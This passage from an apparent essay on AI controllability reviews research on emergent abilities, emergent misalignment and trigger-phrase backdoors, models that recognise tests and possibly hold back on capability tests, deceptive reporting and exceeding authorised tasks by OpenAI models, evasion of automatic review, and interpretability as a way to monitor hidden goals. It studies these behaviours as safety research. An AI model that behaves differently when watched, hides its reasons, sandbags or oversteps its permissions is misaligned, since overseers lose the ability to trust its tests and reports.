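Belrose and Pope rely heavily on experiments, so their case depends heavily on whether a copy of a model tested in a laboratory behaves like one deployed as an agent. Soares doubts that a capable AI would be fooled, because it would have many ways to tell a real opportunity from a staged one. The absence of observer effects does not resolve this objection. A model treats identical inputs identically, but a fake database is not identical to a real one, and a difference the tester overlooked may still affect the output.

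Control over an agent's surroundings can also fail, as it did when supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

Byrnes has a different worry about resets. He expects the most powerful future systems to keep learning as they work, as people do, so even reading a newspaper would make such a system slightly different from the one that was tested. Belrose replied that developers can include this learning in their experiments by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and observing the results. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, pointed out that someone who had studied him closely for a year would still understand him after he read a newspaper. Byrnes agreed about newspapers, but thought the better comparison was with how a person's values change over several years in a job.

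This objection mostly doesn't apply to today's models, because their parameters stay fixed in use. Byrnes himself finds many of Belrose and Pope's claims plausible for systems trained as language models are now, along with some of the pessimists' claims. Agents are a partial exception, because their notes and saved files can work as a memory. An engineer can quickly wipe those files, but nobody can erase the effects an agent has already had on other people, such as suppliers it has paid or customers it has written to.

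Byrnes also thinks an easy method of control would not be enough, because some people would not use it. Some would want an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, and others would build one just to see what happened. This is a fair objection to the 1 per cent estimate, though making it means granting that control could be technically easy.

Belrose and Pope expect control to last as AI improves, because each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied in the same comments that this works only if each generation can make sure the next one has the right aims. Without that assurance, developers might still use monitoring and audits to get useful work out of a new model while preventing a catastrophe. That would be valuable, but it would not work for a model that behaved well until its tasks became too hard for people to check. Marks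 agreed, and thought that without a concrete plan for passing control from one generation to the next, nobody could justify putting the risk of failure at that step below 1 per cent.

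## Can behaviour be predicted before release?

A developer that plans to use each generation of AI to control the next has to know how a new model will behave before relying on it. So does a company that deploys an agent, because it has to set the agent's permissions in advance. Both need a model of the system, which is one of the four conditions of control. This is an account, however rough, that people can use to predict what the system will do.

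Language models are trained to predict the next token, and developers can forecast their average error on this task extremely well. As developers add parameters, text and computing power in the right proportions, the error falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) note in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that these curves make it less risky to invest in a bigger model. But customers want to know whether the model can add up an invoice and whether it will then pay the right supplier, and developers can't predict either from a scaling law.

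### Abilities that appear suddenly

The best-known example is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Ganguli and colleagues report that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, while the model with 13 billion got 8 per cent and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The average error can still fall smoothly as models grow, because each skill contributes very little to it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

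Experts have also guessed wrong about what larger models would learn. One test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without the design change they had proposed. Dangerous skills might also appear unexpectedly as models grow.

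*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models mostly because of how researchers score the answers. If a correct answer needs five correct tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, the chance of a fully correct answer is *p*⁵.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of five | Chance that all five are right |
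|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |

The model improves by the same amount from row to row, but its score on a test with no partial credit rises from 3 to 59 per cent, with most of the rise near the end. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but GPT-3's scores still fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

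Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its mark goes from zero to one. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. If the probability crosses 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size, the average mark jumps.

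Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 answers by counting the wrong tokens, and most of the sudden jumps in ability disappeared. They also generated more test questions and found that small models which had seemed unable to do the sums were slightly better than chance. A short test cannot detect this, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, multiple choice or exact match.

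Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. In six of the tasks, they found that the error on the correct answers was falling even while the scores stayed flat. But they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would rise sharply.

Users will notice jumps in either case, because they need the whole answer to be right. An invoice total with four correct digits out of five is wrong. The effect is stronger for agents, whose tasks have many steps. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes 36 per cent of its tasks. At 99 per cent it finishes 61 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent, 95 per cent. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are a rough guide, but a modest improvement in each step can still make an agent useful within a single release. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi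 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the score of one of OpenAI's new models on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model had risen enormously. He took this as a sign of how quickly AI goes from slightly helpful to very helpful once it gets good enough.

### What survives the criticism

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) think Schaeffer and colleagues claimed too much. They object to judging arithmetic by counting wrong tokens. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. They also object to a graph in which accuracy appears to improve smoothly, because its vertical axis is logarithmic. On a linear axis, the same points include a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100.

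Some jumps remain when researchers use smoother measures. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Du and colleagues followed three models of up to 32 billion parameters through their training. Performance on two sets of exam questions still rose abruptly when they used the Brier score. How well models learn facts from a small, dense part of their training text also changes abruptly, even when researchers measure the error itself.

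A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues may explain why some evidence shows abilities appearing suddenly as models grow, while other evidence shows gradual improvement. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on counting and addition, changing only the random starting numbers within each size. Near the critical size, the models split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose smoothly. A developer who trains one model at each size would see a sudden jump or a gentle slope depending on luck.

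This explanation seems plausible, though it is best supported for small models on artificial tasks. If it also holds for large models, developers might be able to forecast how likely the next model is to have some ability, but not whether it will have it. Few developers can afford to test this by training a very large model 200 times.

Models of the same size can also have similar average error but different abilities. Elhady and colleagues trained one copy of a model further on Basque text alone, and another on Basque mixed with some English. Both became equally good at predicting Basque text. But their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points, because the copy trained without English had lost much of its ability to learn from examples in its context.

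Sudden jumps in ability may be rarer than the famous cases suggest. Sun and Wang analysed thousands of public models on twelve tests and found no sharp transition on any of them. Scores did rise and fall as models got larger, and they became harder to predict at larger sizes.

It is too strong to claim either that abilities come from nowhere or that every jump in ability is an artefact of scoring. The question is less urgent for control than it first seems, because a developer can test a finished model's arithmetic before release and does not have to predict it from smaller models.

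Behaviour can be predicted before release only for abilities somebody thinks to test. Ganguli and colleagues cite *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, so the game gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

### When a short description is enough

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that both sides of this debate misuse the word emergence. In physics and biology, a system has emergent properties when a coarse description is enough to predict its behaviour. The air in a car tyre contains more than a trillion trillion molecules, but a driver only needs to know the pressure. Emergent properties do not have to appear suddenly or be surprising.

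Emergence in this sense makes prediction and control easier. Krakauer and colleagues point out that engineers can build a bridge without using quantum mechanics, and economists can make useful, if imperfect, forecasts of recessions from a few figures such as interest rates and unemployment. People can also use a coarse description to see where to intervene. The driver adds air until the gauge reads correctly, without having to move particular molecules.

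They distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules and together produce something complicated, as molecules do in a fluid. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes in a great deal of structure from a complicated environment, as brains and economies do. Language models are of the second kind, since training adjusts every parameter individually to fit an enormous body of text.

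Krakauer and colleagues say the word usually applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a short description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly at some point, as water does when it freezes, and the new state needs a new description.
3. Compression: the system builds compressed representations internally and uses them to work better or more cheaply.
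4. Novel bases: the system finds a small set of building blocks, a sort of alphabet, from which it can compose the rest.
5. Generalisation: what the system learned on one task also works on different ones.

It is hard to tell whether a language model meets these conditions, because good answers are not enough to show it. A model that gets 80 per cent of sums right might have learned a compact method for addition, or it might have learned thousands of separate tricks that together cover most sums. Krakauer and colleagues would not call the second case emergent, just as they would not call a pocket calculator emergent, because the training text has in effect programmed the model with the answers.

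Someone who wants to control the model can learn a lot from testing it on a sample of sums if it uses one compact method, since the same method will handle the next sum. The tests are less informative if the model uses thousands of tricks, because the next sum may depend on a trick that nobody has tested.

One of the best candidates for a compact method comes from a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found that the model had formed an internal representation of the board. But a later study described the same representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves. They conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is provocative but incomplete.

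Berti and colleagues accept this standard and say that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against it. But they report some newer support from Yang and colleagues, who found a shared mechanism for simple abstract reasoning in models from three families. Some components turn particular words into general symbols, and others work on those symbols.

Emergence, in the sense that Krakauer and colleagues prefer, would make language models more predictable, although people often cite it as the reason they are unpredictable. For human control, the worrying possibility is that the models have too little of it.

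### A narrow lesson with broad effects

A controller needs to predict both a model's abilities and its conduct, meaning what it does with those abilities when nobody has told it exactly what to do. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known surprise about conduct.

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole but doesn't mention it. The examples contained nothing about politics, personal advice or the future of humanity. Afterwards the model sometimes gave appalling answers on all of these subjects. It said that AI should enslave people, and it gave dangerous advice to users who had asked something innocent. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from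 the original GPT-4o.

The researchers chose the questions, so the 20 per cent figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Even on those questions, most answers were acceptable. But nobody would have looked for a change in these answers, because the training was about code.

Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. So the insecure code alone was not responsible. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly give a user bad code, and applied it elsewhere.

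Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. This version gave misaligned answers to other questions when the phrase was present and seemed normal when it was absent. Testers who did not know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, and they wrote that a mature science of alignment would be able to predict such effects. Researchers at OpenAI made some progress towards this a few months later, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, and compared the features before and after the harmful training. One feature, which they called a toxic persona, stood out. In ordinary text, it was most active on the words of morally dubious characters.

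Strengthening this feature in a normal model made it start to give misaligned answers, and weakening it in a badly trained model improved the answers. The feature could also be used to predict whether a model would show the broad misbehaviour. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to remove most of the problem.

The feature is similar to the persona vectors that Chen and colleagues found for traits such as flattery. It also looks like a coarse description in Krakauer's sense, because it is a single quantity that a developer can measure and that helps predict answers on dozens of unrelated subjects. It also helps explain the two comparisons, since a good teacher might write insecure code for a class, but only a dubious character would slip it into someone's program.

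A developer that trains a model on flawed data now knows to watch this feature. That is useful but limited, because the researchers found the feature only after others had found the misbehaviour, and a different kind of training may shift a trait that nobody is measuring, as happened with flattery in GPT-4o.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a developer that measures the right trait has to assume that the model will behave in use as it does in tests. This assumption has become less reliable as models have become better at detecting tests.

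In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or withholding important information from the user. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

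The fall in covert actions is less encouraging because the models often remarked, in their written reasoning, that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found evidence that this recognition itself made covert actions less likely. The fall might therefore partly reflect better conduct in general and partly better conduct when the model thinks somebody is checking.

A made-up example shows how misleading test results can be when a model recognises some of the tests. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 10 per cent of the situations it takes for real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will overstep in 2 per cent of them. If its successor recognises 95 per cent of tests and is otherwise identical, the rate will fall to 0.5 per cent. The developer will measure a fourfold improvement even though the model's behaviour with customers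 hasn't changed.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a safety report on the model it released in September 2026, lists the model's recognition of tests as a limitation of its alignment results. One remedy is to make tests more like real work, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated the model's deployment on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also never tried to get around an automatic review of its actions, which Sol had done at a rate of 5 per cent.

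But a simulation of one kind of work may not predict how a model behaves in another. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber operations and found it more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, even though Astra looked better behaved than Sol on ordinary coding. A company therefore can't set the new model's permissions based on a single overall judgement of whether it is better behaved.

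Even 54,000 tasks are too few to catch the rarest faults reliably. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has a 58 per cent chance of never appearing in a test of that size.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Tests before release can still find serious problems. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests Astra did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

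Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. But it was also less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, a tendency OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. The two are hard to separate because a refused permission is also an obstacle. This may not be the whole explanation, however, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI still planned to investigate what had caused the decline.

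The cancelled release is good evidence that a developer can find faults in a model's behaviour before customers do, and that it will sometimes act on them to its own disadvantage. It is weaker evidence that tests predict how a model will behave in use, because the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra and so nobody can compare its behaviour in the tests with its behaviour after release.

When models can recognise tests, bad results are also more trustworthy than good ones. If a model that behaves better when it suspects a test still oversteps during one, the fault is probably real, unless the test is so artificial that the behaviour would never come up in practice. If the same model behaves perfectly, the developer learns much less, because the model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

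By November OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the passages of OpenAI's system card that thezvi quotes, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In testing it was also easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI adjusted its refusals in response. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had.

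Similar scores are not very reassuring if the newer model recognises more of the tests. In the made-up example, a successor that recognised 95 per cent of tests and still overstepped in 2 per cent of all tests would be overstepping in 40 per cent of the situations it took for real. This is an extreme case because it assumes the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and there is no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves nearly that badly. But the scores alone cannot rule out that its behaviour has become somewhat worse. The blogger draws the same conclusion and thinks OpenAI is losing ground.

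He also suspects that the model detected tests of its abilities and held back on them. OpenAI's own tests of biological knowledge showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Of two outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. But the three groups may simply have tested different skills. If he is right, developers can no longer infer even a finished model's abilities from its scores, and testing before release becomes a less reliable way to catch abilities that appear suddenly.

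Since GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has required a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use it. This makes sense for agents, which can do damage inside the company that built them. But a model that can detect tests may detect this one too, and evaluators will not be able to tell from its answers whether it did.

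## Can anyone see why a model acts as it does?

Evaluators who cannot rely on a model's answers can instead examine the calculation that produced an answer and the steps that many models write out before answering. Both methods could improve observation, one of the four conditions of control. The payroll programmer found his mistake by reading the program, but doing anything similar with a language model is much harder.

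### Code, classifiers and parameters

The programmer only had to understand the overtime rule, not the whole program. Often nobody understands all of a large old program, as Weizenbaum complained in 1976.

A simple trained classifier can be as easy to read as the overtime rule. Suppose a spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and rejects any message that scores above 1. If training has set "winner" at 2.1 and "meeting" at −1.3, a message containing both scores 0.8 and gets through, and anyone can see why.

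An X-ray classifier may have millions of parameters, none of which means anything on its own. Engineers can still cover parts of the image and see when the classification changes. This shows them which parts affected the result, but not how the classifier used them. Sometimes the list of inputs is enough to suggest a fault. Anyone who knew that Epic's sepsis program used antibiotic prescriptions could have suspected the fault without looking at its parameters.

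Neurons are the small units that produce many of a language model's activations, and anyone running the model can see which ones are active (*The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a typical neuron does several seemingly unrelated jobs, perhaps because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. If the same neuron is active on contracts, recipes and Korean verbs, a reader can infer very little from seeing it active.

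### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead to one output token. Researchers make and test one as follows:

1. They train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate much of the first. It has 30 million features instead of neurons. Few are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 9.
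2. They label a feature by reading passages of text on which it is active.
3. They run a prompt through the replacement model. Where its numbers differ from the original's, they add a correction that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
4. They calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the output, and draw the strongest links as a graph. They then group features with related meanings.
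5. They go back to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph includes a group of features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

For the prompt 36+59, the graph has two parallel routes. In the approximate route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for the last digits 6 and 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. Together the routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The approximate route can be off by almost five without changing the answer.

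When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a different process, so its explanation need not match its method.

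People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues mention research on choice blindness in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In these experiments, people choose one of two photographs, the experimenter secretly hands them the other, and many explain why they chose the one they were handed.

The addition graph also offers evidence on whether a model has a compact method for arithmetic or thousands of separate tricks. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active on tables of astronomical measurements and on lists of references. In one reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore uses at least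 some of the same parts for very different tasks, even if its method is not the one taught in school.

Such clear results are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph covers a single token. A trained reader usually needs an hour or two to understand one, and more time to test it.

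Labels can also make features look tidier than they are. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (January 2026) tried to repeat some of Anthropic's main results on the open model Llama 3.1, using sparse autoencoders, another tool for separating activations into features. They could extract features and steer the model with them, but they urged major caution. The title gives an example of the problem, since a supervisor who saw only the label "coffee" would not expect the feature to be active on coffins.

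### Words the model has not written

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a newer tool that is much quicker to use to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. "Global workspace" refers to a theory of the human brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once and people can report it.

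Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model's activations make it more likely to write. For each layer of the network, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations *h* would alter the final activations, at the current token and later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

The method multiplies the activations at that layer by J, then applies the model's usual last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. This produces a ranked list of words. J is an average over many prompts because, in any single prompt, an activation might favour a word for reasons specific to that prompt.

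One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was prominent in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, similar swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

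Only about 25 of these word directions were noticeably active at once, and they accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Much of what the model does bypasses them. In one test, the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model read a Spanish passage. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

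The lens may be especially useful with models that recognise tests. In some alignment tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, the models sometimes showed malicious tendencies that had not been visible in their original answers. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

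The same researchers found that training a model to talk about honesty can make it more honest. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it only on good replies. They then tested it without interruptions, asking it to summarise an agent's progress from transcripts in which the agent had invented a software bug. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they suppressed 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. This is good evidence that the words in the lens can affect what the model does.

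Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model for misbehaviour. It shows only concepts that fit in a single token, and they can't make sense of some of its lists. It also doesn't show how the concepts relate, so a supervisor who saw "customer", "deceive" and "refuse" in a list could not tell whether the model was about to deceive the customer or refuse to. Training might also make a bad habit so routine that it bypasses the word directions, as writing fluent Spanish does.

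*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant and can help make models safer, but warns that it is easy to read too much into results that researchers interpret after the fact. A commenter on the review observes that the lens finds a model's variables but not how the model computes them. An evaluator can see "spider" in the lens, but needs something like an attribution graph to find out how the model produced it.

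Attempts to repeat the results have had mixed success. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of them on an open model. But the forum post *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports failure on a small OpenAI model from 2019. The model's size may explain the failure, since Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large commercial models and do not know how well their findings apply to smaller ones.

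### Reasoning on the page

Anyone can read a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, without special tools. Earlier automation had nothing quite like it. A flight computer may keep a log, but the log contains only what a programmer decided in advance to record, just as the control panel at Three Mile Island showed only what its designers had chosen to display. A model's written reasoning can include things nobody foresaw, such as a remark that the situation looks like a test.

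Written reasoning is also part of the calculation, because each token enters the context and affects later ones. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do before it has to write down an intermediate result. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the strongest word directions harmed a model's mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They think the written steps held information that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

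A model can therefore be expected to write out much of its real reasoning on a long and difficult problem, but it may write out none of it on a short one. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, while the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the lens, each at a later layer than the one before.

A model's written reasoning can also be unfaithful, misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The prompt included a claim that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer exactly 4, but the true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755. The attribution graph showed that Haiku had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, Haiku correctly found 8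 whatever answer the prompt suggested.

A model's explanation sometimes matches the mechanism behind its answer. Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, explaining that the case looked like pre-eclampsia. The graph included features for pre-eclampsia, which the prompt had not mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a symptom of a different illness. A doctor who saw only the text could not tell that this explanation matched the mechanism and the one for the cosine did not.

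Training can also teach a model not to disclose its reasons. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of automated graders, and had penalised for mentioning those biases. The model did not reveal its goal when asked. But a feature representing the biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, and in only 1 of 100 when they removed the conversational format. It helped that they knew which goal to look for, which an evaluator of an ordinary new model would not know.

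A 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor's.

### Whether control needs an explanation

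People control many things they can't explain. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though nobody fully knows how it works. Regulators allow it because trials showed that it helps and blood tests show when the dose is too high. Companies can't see how an accountant thinks, so they audit the books. Pilots fly without having read the flight computer's code. The crew at Cali needed to know only that R stood for a different beacon, not how the software worked. OpenAI didn't need a full explanation of the flattering version of GPT-4o to withdraw it.

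But language models differ from aircraft, lithium and accountants in important ways. Pilots can do without an explanation partly because the manufacturer's engineers can usually find one when an aircraft malfunctions. Lithium acts the same way whether or not a patient is in a trial, whereas some language models behave differently when they detect a test. Managers have long experience of what tempts accountants, but nobody has comparable experience with language models. Researchers were surprised when training on insecure code led a model to give dangerous advice on other subjects.

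Whether control needs an explanation therefore depends on what people are trying to do. A company can cap its invoice agent's payments without one. If it wants to raise the cap because the agent did well in tests, it has to judge whether the good behaviour will continue, and evidence from inside the model would help. Interpretability methods cannot yet reliably show whether it will. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists predicting behaviour in novel situations among the field's unsolved problems.

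If today's tools find no problem in a model, that is weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and her method would find such a goal a quarter of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7 per cent. With a method that found 95 per cent of such goals, it would fall to about 0.6 per cent. These numbers are made up, but Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that finding nothing with their method would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

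As with tests of behaviour, a bad result is more useful than a good one. If "secretly" and "trick" keep appearing in the lens while an agent writes code, a company has good reason to restrict the agent and check its work, even if nobody can explain what produced the words.

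## Can human supervisors keep up?

A company that decides to check an agent's work needs people who can do so and act on what they find in time. During the Bun translation, agents wrote code far faster than anyone could read it. Supervisors can stop most agents with a button, but it is less clear that they will press it on the right occasions, or soon enough.

### Ashby's law

Leveson took the four conditions of control from W. Ross Ashby, who also described a limit on what any controller can achieve. He called it the law of requisite variety.

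Suppose a saw cuts planks too long by a whole number of millimetres from 0 to 11, so there are twelve possible disturbances. A worker measures each plank and can respond in three ways, by shaving off 0, 4 or 8 millimetres. If he always chooses the best response, each plank ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 millimetres too long. No rule for choosing can reduce the number of outcomes below four, because at least one of the three responses has to serve for four or more of the twelve disturbances, and shaving the same amount off planks of four different lengths leaves four different lengths.

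If D is the number of disturbances, R the number of responses and O the number of outcomes, then

O ≥ D / R

or, in logarithms, log O ≥ log D − log R. To get every plank right, the worker needs twelve responses.

The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances never produces the same outcome. It also gives only a minimum. The worker reaches that minimum if he measures every plank correctly before he shaves it, and does worse if he measures badly.

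Applied naively, the law makes language models look impossible to supervise. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different replies of 100 tokens each. A supervisor who can only approve or reject has two responses, which under the law can at most halve the number of possible outcomes and still leave an enormous number.

But the law's assumption fails if the worker can also throw a plank away, because the outcome is then the same however long the plank was. Similarly, an invoice agent might attempt thousands of different wrong payments, but if a supervisor refuses them all, the result is always an unpaid invoice. A single response can therefore deal with any number of disturbances. Most differences between texts also don't matter to the company, such as which of a million polite wordings the agent uses to remind a customer about a bill.

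A stop command works only if stopping is acceptable. An invoice can usually wait until Monday, but an agent that stops halfway through updating a database may leave it in a worse state than before. A stop command removes much of the supervisor's need for many different responses, but the supervisor still has to tell good actions from bad ones in time to intervene. Blocking every payment would prevent mistaken payments, but it would also block the legitimate ones.

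### Having a stop button and using it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) distinguishes between what a system can do (intrinsic variety) and what it will actually do (effective variety). It also uses the term temporal variety for the ability to observe and respond often enough and fast enough. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year lacks temporal variety, however powerful the furnace. The Swiss air force lacked it in 2014 because it operated only during business hours. When an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians.

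Their use of "variety" is looser than Ashby's, since it includes, for example, the heating power of a furnace, but the distinction is useful for thinking about supervisors. An engineer with a stop button can approve an action or stop it, but if she approves everything without reading it, she has only one response in practice. R is then 1, and Ashby's formula gives O ≥ D, so she removes none of the agent's mistakes. If she reads everything carefully but gets to the log an hour after the agent deleted the orders, she is too late to stop the deletion.

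Chin and colleagues also describe how sheer volume can overwhelm a controller. A company that can easily answer one freedom of information request may miss the legal deadline if a thousand arrive together. AI makes such volume easier to produce. Courts, for example, may face fake evidence that takes little effort to generate but a lot to check.

A company can also give the agent fewer permissions. This reduces the disturbances instead of adding responses, but it leaves the agent with less variety of its own. Chin and colleagues compare this to a delivery company that limits its drivers' discretion. The drivers cause fewer surprises but are less able to get around a closed road.

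### Bainbridge's ironies

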